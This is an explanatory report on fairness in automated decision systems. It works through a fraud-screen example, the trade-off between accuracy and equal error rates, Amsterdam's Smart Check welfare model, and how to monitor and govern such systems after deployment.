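**European Union.** EU law prohibits direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment and in access to services but, again, allows some positive action. Sound statistics do not always justify treating groups differently. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. The deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act adds a practical obstacle, because applying a threshold that depends on ethnicity would require people's ethnicity data for as long as the system runs.

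The payments company has more freedom because its thresholds depend on where customers live. Residence is not a protected characteristic in UK law, but it often correlates with nationality, so the company might still have to justify the practice as proportionate. EU rules are stricter for banks, which must not discriminate by nationality or residence when people living in the EU apply for or use a payment account. The company should take legal advice in both countries before it sets different thresholds.

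Tying the threshold to the cause of the errors is usually safer. If poor pictures produce most of the false matches, police can require a higher score for every poor picture, whoever is in it. If short credit records make the fraud screen unreliable, the company can be more cautious about freezing any account with a short record. Such rules require no data on ethnicity, but they may only partly narrow the gap.

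### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The company can also freeze accounts with very high scores and send those with middling scores to an investigator, who can use more information, such as what the customer says in a phone call.

In country B, 70 accounts score between the current threshold and the higher one, of which 40 are honest and 30 are fraudulent. If investigators judge 90 per cent of each kind correctly, they would wrongly freeze 4 honest accounts and catch 27 fraudulent ones. The company could also review the 180 accounts just below the current threshold, which in the earlier example include 45 missed frauds.

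| Rule in country B | Accounts reviewed | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 0 | 10% | 70% |
| Higher threshold | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| Higher threshold, with review of the 70 accounts between the two | 70 | 5.5% | 68.5% |
| The same, with review of the 180 accounts just below the current threshold | 250 | 7.2% | 88.8% |

Reviewing 70 accounts gives honest customers almost all the benefit of the higher threshold and misses only three more frauds than the current screen. Reviewing 250 makes fewer errors of both kinds than the current screen, but requires checking a quarter of all accounts in country B. The company could review the same range of scores in both countries to avoid treating customers differently based on where they live.

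These gains depend on investigators judging each flag for themselves. If they approved half of the 70 flags without looking, the false positive rate would be 7.75 per cent instead of 5.5. UK police already have two people review each match, yet the inspectorate found officers who relied too heavily on the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that officers in the United States had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

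Reviewing a face match is especially weak as a check if the reviewer only looks at the two faces again. The software picked that person out of millions because of the resemblance, so the reviewer is likely to see it too. Independent evidence is more useful. The man arrested for the distant burglary offered proof that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, and checking it first could have spared him the arrest.

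Review also burdens honest customers. If the company freezes accounts until an investigator has reviewed them, 40 honest customers in country B lose access to their money while they wait, even though most get it back. The company should therefore compare the number of honest customers sent to review in each country, how long they wait, and the final decisions. It should also measure the investigators' error rates in each country, because investigators who are more suspicious of customers in country B would reopen the gap that review was meant to close.

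## What a narrower gap costs in overall accuracy

Making both error rates equal in the two countries would lower the fraud screen's overall accuracy from 92.8 to 90.6 per cent, raising the number of errors from 790 to 1,030 in 11,000 accounts. But the company may not need to close the gap completely, and closing the last part of it lowers accuracy the most.

### Plotting accuracy against the gap

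To compare the choices, an analyst plots each model or rule as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the remaining gap on the other. For equalized odds, the gap is usually the larger of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The current screen has an accuracy of 92.8 per cent and a gap of 10 points. A point is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If a company's model or rule is on the frontier, the company can narrow the gap only by giving up accuracy. Otherwise, it can improve one measure without worsening the other.

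The table gives the frontier for the fraud screen, using the thresholds described earlier and random changes to decisions where necessary.

| Largest gap allowed | Rates in A (false positive, true positive) | Rates in B | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5%, 80% | 5%, 55% | 780 | 92.9% |
| 10 points | 5%, 80% | 10%, 70% | 790 | 92.8% |
| 5 points | 4.6%, 73.8% | 9.6%, 68.8% | 816 | 92.6% |
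| 2 points | 3.7%, 59.1% | 5.7%, 57.1% | 873 | 92.1% |
| 1 point | 4%, 56% | 5%, 55% | 930 | 91.5% |
| None | 5%, 55% | 5%, 55% | 1,030 | 90.6% |

Narrowing the gap from 10 points to 5 lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points, while closing the last 2 points lowers it by 1.4. Exact equality reduces accuracy so much partly because it may require making some decisions at random. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a gap of 5 points avoids random decisions.

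The equal-rates screen is only 1.5 points more accurate than one that flagged nobody, which would also have no gap.

Neighbouring rows may be impossible to tell apart. With only 200 frauds in country B, the margin of error for the gap in true positive rates is about 7 points, more than the difference between the 5-point row and the 1-point row.

### What accuracy leaves out

The most accurate option in the table raises the threshold only in country B. The screen then wrongly flags 40 fewer honest customers there but misses 30 more frauds. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the net reduction of 10 errors raises accuracy in country B from 86 to 87 per cent. However, the change also widens the gap in true positive rates and, on the earlier estimates of harm per error, increases total harm.

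The 5-point option seems to do little harm for the same reason. It makes only 26 more errors than the current screen, but it misses 64 more frauds and wrongly freezes 38 fewer accounts. On the same estimates, total harm rises by about €22,000, or 14 per cent. The company should therefore plot expected harm instead of accuracy, or at least report the two kinds of error separately. Users may care about a different effect. UK police chiefs reversed an increase in their face-matching threshold because searches were producing fewer leads.

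### A lower bound for equal error rates

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a minimum error rate for any yes-or-no decision that has the same true and false positive rates in two groups with different base rates:

error rate ≥ smaller of (base rate, 1 − base rate) × (1 − gap in selection rates ÷ gap in base rates)

The base rate here is the combined rate for both groups, which is 10.9 per cent for the fraud screen. With a true positive rate of 55 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent in both countries, the screen flags 10 per cent of accounts in country A and 15 per cent in country B. The gap in selection rates is therefore 5 points, half the gap in base rates, so the error rate must be at least 10.9 × (1 − 0.5), or about 5.5 per cent. The actual error rate is 9.4 per cent.

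The bound is loose because it is calculated as if there were no more honest customers than fraudsters, which understates the number of false positives. For a condition that affects less than half of people, the bound is exact only if the model produces no false positives. It is more useful for measuring the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates. If the company also wanted to cut the gap in selection rates to 2 points, at least 8.7 per cent of decisions would be wrong.

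### Adjusted thresholds against specialised training

If narrowing the gap lowers overall accuracy, a better method might reduce the loss. Cruz and Hardt tested this by training 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five of the datasets came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. The main tests compared four racial groups. For each census task, they trained 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 settings of each. The fairness methods included the reductions method and two that alter the data before training.

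Earlier comparisons had two faults. Researchers often compared specialised methods that left a small gap with threshold adjustments that left none, although closing the last part of a gap can reduce accuracy the most. They also applied the methods to different models, so a method could look better only because its underlying scores were better.

To remedy the second fault, Cruz and Hardt used "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained to be fair and resetting its thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring the gap. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's scores are. They then chose the model that was most accurate after this step and adjusted its thresholds to meet a series of limits on the gap, 1 point apart. On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The two faults may explain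 why Agarwal and colleagues found that their reductions method generally did as well as threshold adjustment or better.

Matsui Smola and Smola reached a compatible result on three datasets. Adjusted thresholds achieved the best possible trade-off between fairness and predictive power until the error rates were as informative as equality allowed. The reductions method came close to this trade-off when the limits were tight, but most models built on features with group information removed did much worse.

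Fairness training was still useful in some cases. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model used a fairness method. This could be partly because some of these methods use much more computation. The reductions method, for example, took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

The comparison shows which method loses the least accuracy, but even that loss may not be small. It also leaves out images and text. Threshold adjustment is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, which is more likely for a large table of census data than for a fraud screen with 200 frauds in one country. It also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and using that information may be unlawful.

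### Studies that found little or no cost

In 2021 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found that narrowing the gap caused a negligible loss of accuracy in public programmes that used predictions to allocate limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. A small loss is plausible because, if a programme can help only 500 people, replacing the last few chosen from one group with the next few from another changes the expected benefit very little, provided their predicted needs are similar.

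Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that fairness need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. They estimated that Black defendants' risk scores in the COMPAS data were 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of otherwise similar people. They then trained an ordinary model on the data, counting COMPAS scores of 6 or more as high risk, and used a grid search to produce versions with smaller gaps in selection rates. In the version with almost no gap, accuracy was 30.9 per cent lower for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent lower for everyone else.

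These losses partly measure disagreement with COMPAS itself, so the researchers also compared the predictions with records of reoffending within two years.

| | Ordinary model | Model with almost no selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |
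| All errors | 321 | 424 |

The study is inconsistent about which error it calls a false positive, so the table follows the study's explanation of its results. On that reading, the fairer model made 32 per cent more errors. It wrongly rated only three people high risk, which suggests it rated few people high risk. The researchers report equivalent results when they required equalized odds instead of equal selection rates.

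The claim that fairness does not really reduce accuracy therefore depends on the labels. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They cite figures in which Black people account for 29 per cent of US drug arrests but about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. They also point out that courts mainly want to predict violent crime, while the records include arrests for minor offences. So a model may get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting violence.

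The table allows a rough test of this argument. The fairer model missed 190 more recorded reoffenders than the ordinary one and wrongly rated 87 fewer people high risk. For the two models to make equal numbers of errors, about 52 of those 190 people, or 27 per cent, would need to have committed no offence of the kind the court cares about. That is possible if the court cares only about violence, but the study does not measure this share. Unrecorded offences would favour the ordinary model, because some of the 87 people may have reoffended without being caught.

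Even if many labels are wrong, a fairness constraint changes people's ratings until the groups match, whether or not their own records are accurate. Better labels would be a more direct remedy, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that nobody has reliable data on who actually commits crimes.

They compare their results with an earlier study of US mortgages, which Khern-am-nuai co-wrote. In that study, a fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, almost 15 for Black applicants and 2 for others. The model had learned from lenders' past approvals, so lower accuracy meant less agreement with those decisions. The results don't show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

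### Why the results differ

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of problems with how its data were collected and measured. They also left out a popular German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975. Results on such data may not apply elsewhere. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a 2015 study in which several ways of altering the data before training removed disparities with little loss of accuracy. But in Cruz and Hardt's larger tests, methods of this kind did poorly on every dataset.

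A study that allows a 5-point gap will usually report a much smaller loss of accuracy than one that requires no gap. The number of groups also matters, because a model that has to match more groups may have to change more decisions. On the census income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 points when the researchers included only white and Black people.

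When labels are wrong, measured accuracy can fall while true accuracy rises, or the reverse. Fairness constraints can also improve the model itself. Cruz and Hardt cite research in which these constraints helped models learn from noisy labels by improving results for small groups neglected in ordinary training.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on the starting model. If the model is already as good as it can be, narrowing the gap must reduce accuracy. If it isn't, the company may be able to narrow the gap and improve accuracy together. Suppose more data from country B enabled the screen to catch 80 per cent of frauds there and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest customers, the same rates as in country A. The gap would disappear and overall accuracy would rise to 93.4 per cent. The company can also search for an equally accurate model with a narrower gap, but this works only if training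 happened to produce a model with a larger gap than necessary.

### The levelling-down criticism

Equalizing the error rates would make the fraud screen miss 250 more frauds in country A without helping anyone in country B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods cause this kind of harm because they are designed to make groups equal, regardless of how well each group is treated.

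A system that predicts lung cancer might miss more cases among Black patients than white ones. Its developers can start by rating more Black patients high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become unacceptable, the only way to close it with the same system is to miss more cancers among white patients, which does not help any Black patients.

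Methods that narrow the gap while keeping accuracy as high as possible tend to make results a little better for the worse-served group and a little worse for the other. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model's confidence in it is low, and both groups contain such cases. Closing the gap only by improving results for the worse-served group would mean reversing decisions made with higher confidence, which would reduce accuracy more.

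Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They made the Fairlearn models more complex than in the original example so that the models could distinguish between groups. In the experiments by Matsui Smola and Smola, making error rates exactly equal did not reduce predictive power for the harder-to-predict group, so the whole loss fell on the other group. Such losses are not visible in a report that gives only the size of the gap.

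Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making one group worse off can sometimes be justified. A college might have to cut funding for men's sport to pay for women's. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until a dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved, which put pressure on the state to extend the right to everyone. A developer could similarly withhold a model's better performance from one group until the model's owner improved the results for another. But they think such reasons rarely apply to fairness methods in practice, because developers seldom consider who is harmed or what the harm is meant to achieve.

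### Minimum standards for every group

Their alternative is to require a minimum level of performance for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. The company might require the screen to catch at least 80 per cent of frauds in each country. Country A already meets this standard, so its results would not change.

The company could meet it in country B by lowering the threshold there. If the frauds just below the current threshold are evenly spread, the screen would catch 20 more frauds and wrongly flag 60 more honest customers. Overall accuracy would be 92.5 per cent, much higher than with equal error rates, and total harm would fall from €157,000 to €155,000. But honest customers in country B would be worse off, because their false positive rate would rise from 10 to 17.5 per cent.

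The company therefore needs a standard for each kind of error. Suppose it also required a false positive rate of at most 8 per cent. No threshold considered so far meets both standards in country B, so the company would have to improve the screen or stop relying on it alone. If investigators reviewed 250 accounts there, as described earlier, the company would meet both standards, with a true positive rate of 88.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 7.2 per cent.

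Minimum standards also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose the numbers, and a low standard permits a large gap. If the company required only a 50 per cent true positive rate, the screen could catch 95 per cent of frauds in one country and 50 per cent in the other and still pass, so a tolerance band for the gap is still useful alongside the minimum. Small groups are also hard to test. A measured rate of 80 per cent on 200 frauds has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

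### Errors that shift a burden

The criticism is most persuasive when good performance for one group takes nothing from another, as in cancer screening. Defenders of equal error rates can reply that some systems distribute a burden, and that people who have so far avoided it should bear their share. The company's fraud checks, for example, protect all of its customers, but honest customers in country B are twice as likely as those in country A to lose access to their money because of the checks.

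Suppose the company raises the threshold in country B, which spares 40 honest customers but misses 30 more frauds. To catch as much fraud as before, it lowers the threshold in country A. If it flags two more honest customers there for each additional fraud it catches, 60 more honest customers will have their accounts frozen. The false positive rate would then be 5.7 per cent in country A and 5 per cent in country B, and overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, to 92.6 per cent.

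Customers in country A are worse off, but their loss makes it possible to protect customers in country B without catching less fraud overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise losses that do nothing to help the worse-served group, so their objection does not apply here. The same reasoning supports random checks, such as those that replaced the Dutch student finance agency's risk profiles, even if they fall on some people the old system would have left alone. It does not support flagging honest customers in country A at random just to match country B's rate.

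## Monitoring the gap after deployment

Suppose the extra data from country B closed the gap, and the fraud screen now catches 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest customers in both countries. The company has shown this only for the accounts in its test, and the gap can reopen once the screen is in use.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

A deployed model may score people who differ from those it was tested on. In the chest X-ray study, narrowing a gap in Boston did not reliably narrow it at other hospitals. Records also go out of date. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, warns that a municipal algorithm may treat someone as too wealthy for benefits because nobody has updated an old record of their savings. If one group's records are out of date more often, that group will suffer more of these errors.

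People also adapt to the system. If fraudsters learn that the screen tends to flag large transfers at night, they may switch to small ones during the day. After retraining, the screen will be more likely to flag small daytime transfers, and the country where honest customers make more such transfers will get more false flags.

Staff can create a gap even if the model has none. For example, a model might wrongly freeze the accounts of 5 per cent of honest customers in both country A and country B. If investigators release half of those accounts within a day in A but only a quarter in B, 2.5 per cent of honest customers in A and 3.75 per cent in B will still be locked out the next day.

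Finally, a model's decisions affect the data used to retrain it. If investigators in country B wrongly confirm 10 of the 40 honest accounts the screen flags, those 10 enter the training data as frauds. The next version will flag more accounts like them, and investigators may wrongly confirm some of those too. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes such a "discriminatory loop", in which a self-learning model more often flagged non-Dutch nationals as possible fraudsters. Random checks of unflagged accounts weaken the loop by adding cases the model did not select.

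### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a real problem.

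The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input affects the score. The developers left out sex, nationality and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

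Amsterdam wanted to spread wrongful welfare fraud investigations evenly across groups, so it compared the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the first version of the model. The percentages imply group sizes of about 876 Dutch and 345 non-Dutch applicants, which can be used to calculate confidence intervals.

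| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 18.5 (12.3 to 24.6) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 (8.9 to 27.2) |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 (−15.0 to 2.5) |

The gap on the city's chosen measure could be due to chance, but the gap in false positive rates is far too large for that. Like LinkedIn's formula, the city's measure divides by the size of the whole group. This understates the gap here because 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled as needing investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

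The first version of the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and the label "investigation worthy". Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women.

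In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on real applications. A staff member reviewed each flag with a checklist of six questions before deciding whether to refer the case to an investigator. The direction of the bias changed, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

### How much of the reversal chance could explain

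The model scored 1,582 applications in the pilot and flagged 408, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling. These totals allow a rough test, but an exact one would need the counts for each group, which Lighthouse Reports published with its own article.

Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the flags were wrong. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of 1.22 would then run from 0.94 to 1.58, so the difference between women and men could be due to chance. The difference would be statistically significant only if more than about three quarters of the flags were wrong.

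If the mix of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was the same as in the earlier figures, Dutch applicants would have had to be wrongly flagged about 3.7 percentage points more often than non-Dutch applicants for the difference to be statistically significant. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation here.

The early result was also uncertain. The test had 876 Dutch and 345 non-Dutch applicants, which gives the city's measure a margin of error of more than 4 points. A model that appears to treat the groups equally in such a test may still have a gap of several points in either direction.

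Other explanations are possible. Whether a flag counts as wrong depends on staff judgement, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators cleared Dutch applicants more readily during the pilot, more flags of Dutch applicants would have counted as wrong. Applicants in the pilot also differed from the people in the training data, so weights that balanced the old cases may have overcorrected for the new ones.

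### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that needed one. It suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but raising it would not necessarily have removed the bias. Comparing the model with the old method is difficult because, according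 to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check. Leaving a random share of applications with the caseworkers would have given the city a fair comparison.

Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. A tolerance band would have turned the city's requirement into one that the model could pass or fail. The city would have needed about 2,750 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The project manager wanted to continue for perhaps another 12 months, which would have supplied about 4,000 applications at the pilot's pace.

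Other critics thought that no test result could justify the model. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It thought that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting for nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off, and that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

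These objections are about whether the city should profile applicants at all, so a smaller gap would not answer them. But stopping the pilot did not end the unequal treatment, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

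### What to track, and how often

The company should track several rates in each country, because some are available much sooner than others.

| Rate in each country | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts flagged | The same day | Different customers, more fraud or a shift in scores |
| Precision | When investigators finish | More wrong flags, less fraud or different judgements by staff |
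| Share of flags that staff overturn, and how long accounts stay frozen | Within weeks | Staff treat flags differently |
| False positive rate | After investigations and random checks | More honest customers lose access to their money |
| False negative rate | After random checks and late reports from victims | The screen misses more fraud |

How often the company should judge an error rate depends on how quickly cases accumulate. Country B has 800 honest accounts a month, enough to notice a large rise in false positives within a month. Missed frauds take longer to measure. If the company randomly checks 200 unflagged accounts there each month, it can estimate the false negative rate only to within 8 or 9 percentage points after one month, and to within 3 or 4 after six.

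A country with 80 honest accounts a month would take two and a half years to produce as much data as country B produces in a quarter. The company can still publish the counts, but it will learn more about that country by having someone read the file on every wrongly frozen account.

### An alert rule for country B

If the underlying false positive rate is 5 per cent in both countries, the gap measured each month from 800 honest accounts in country B and 9,000 in country A will still vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. An alert set at 1.96 standard errors, the usual limit for a single test, would fire by chance about once every 20 months. A company that monitored 40 such countries would get about 24 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them.

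With a limit of 3 standard errors, 40 countries would produce only about one false alarm a year. The company could therefore use two alerts:

- **Monthly:** the false positive rates differ by more than 2.4 points.
- **Quarterly:** the rates over the past three months differ by more than 1.4 points.

The second alert finds smaller gaps because it uses three times as much data.

| True false positive rate in B | True gap | Chance of a monthly alert | Chance of a quarterly alert |
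|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 6% | 1 point | 5% | 21% |
| 7% | 2 points | 33% | 87% |
| 8% | 3 points | 73% | over 99% |
| 10% | 5 points | 99% | over 99% |

An alert should start an investigation, not an automatic change to the model. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 68 of country B's 800 honest accounts (8.5 per cent) in March, while country A's rate stays at 5 per cent. The 3.5-point gap triggers the monthly alert. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 5.5 points, and the company tolerates gaps of up to 2 points in either direction, so the gap may still be acceptable. The March figure is also likely to be too high, since the company is examining it only because it was unusual.

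The company should therefore look for a cause and wait for April's figures before deciding whether to act. If the screen flags 74 honest accounts in April, the gap for that month alone is 4.25 points, with an interval of 2.2 to 6.3. The whole interval lies outside the band, so the company should act. If a false flag could lead to worse harm than a frozen account, such as a wrongful arrest, the company should suspend the system at the first alert and investigate afterwards.

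### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

The share of accounts flagged is the easiest early warning to monitor, but it can miss a serious problem. If the screen went back to its old error rates in country B, it would flag 22 per cent of accounts there instead of 20, because a fall in correct flags would largely offset the rise in wrong ones. A change that small could be due to chance. But precision would drop from 80 to 64 per cent, which would be obvious once investigators had checked a month's flags.

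Changes in how a model reaches its scores can be checked earlier, before outcomes are known. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes calculating how much each input contributes to each prediction, then comparing these contributions in the training data and in new data. A second model is trained to tell the two sets of contributions apart. If it can, the way the first model treats people has changed. In his experiments, this was more sensitive than comparing the inputs themselves. A similar test compares the contributions for two groups to see whether the model treats them differently.

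For the fraud screen, this check might show that a customer's payment method had begun to affect predictions much more in country B, but not whether the resulting flags were wrong. It would also miss a change in how the inputs relate to fraud. If honest customers and fraudsters swapped habits, the inputs and their contributions could look the same as before while the model made many more errors.

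Sometimes group membership is missing too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines the risk profiles of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, with a tool that searches for bias without demographic data. Such a tool can flag possible bias, but the company would still need to find out who the affected people are.

### Who may change the model or switch it off

The company should decide before launch who can act on an alert. In the UK, police forces that wanted more leads persuaded their chiefs to lower the face-matching threshold again, and the Universal Credit assessment defined a "notable" disparity without specifying what to do about one. The table shows one way to divide the decisions.

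| Decision | Who takes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatic freezes in one country and send flags to investigators | The monitoring team, on the same day | A confirmed alert or evidence of serious harm |
| Change a threshold | A manager who is not judged on the amount of fraud caught | Estimates of both error rates in each country |
| Retrain the model | The model's developers, with an independent reviewer's approval | The new version passes the original test on recent accounts |
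| Switch the model off | A named executive outside the development team | The gap stays outside the band after an agreed period for repairs |
| Switch it back on | A committee that includes customer representatives | A new test, published with its results |

Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it, since a few days without automatic freezes usually do less harm than months of wrongful ones. But the company needs to know the error rates of whatever replaces the model. If investigators make more mistakes in country B than the model does, switching the model off will widen the gap.

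Public bodies may also have a legal reason to monitor. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions, including periodic checks for discrimination. Çapkurt considers these checks important but disputes that meeting the conditions is enough to make the profiling lawful.

If an organisation does not act on a gap in error rates, a regulator may. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US retailer whose staff, acting on false face recognition matches, confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Comparing error rates between stores could have revealed the problem much earlier.

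### What to publish

A useful public record lets an outsider recalculate the gap and see what the organisation did about it. For the fraud screen, it should give:

- the model version, the threshold and the dates covered
- the definition of each group and each error rate
- the number of honest and fraudulent accounts in each country, how many the screen flagged, and how the company established which were which
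- the gap, its confidence interval and the tolerance band
- how often staff overturned flags, how long accounts stayed frozen and how many customers complained
- every alert, its cause if known, and any change to the model.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests algorithms for bias, published an audit of DUO's student grant checks that is a good model for monitoring. It follows students by migration background through the whole process: the students the agency started with, those the risk profile selected, those staff then picked by hand, how far staff followed the algorithm's prediction, the findings of unlawful use, and the students who objected. Readers can therefore see at which step a difference arose. Algorithm Audit examined the system after the harm had occurred, whereas a monitoring record would need the same breakdown at regular intervals.

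Smart Check's public entry is less informative. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the model's data sources and the steps at which staff review a case, and says that the model is out of use. But the entry was last changed in September 2025 and still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It gives no results from the pilot, which had indicated the opposite two years earlier.

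Publishing counts for very small groups can identify people. If the screen wrongly flagged one customer in a country with 20 accounts, neighbours or colleagues might guess who it was. The company can combine several months' figures for that country until the counts are large enough to publish, and give the full figures to a regulator in the meantime.
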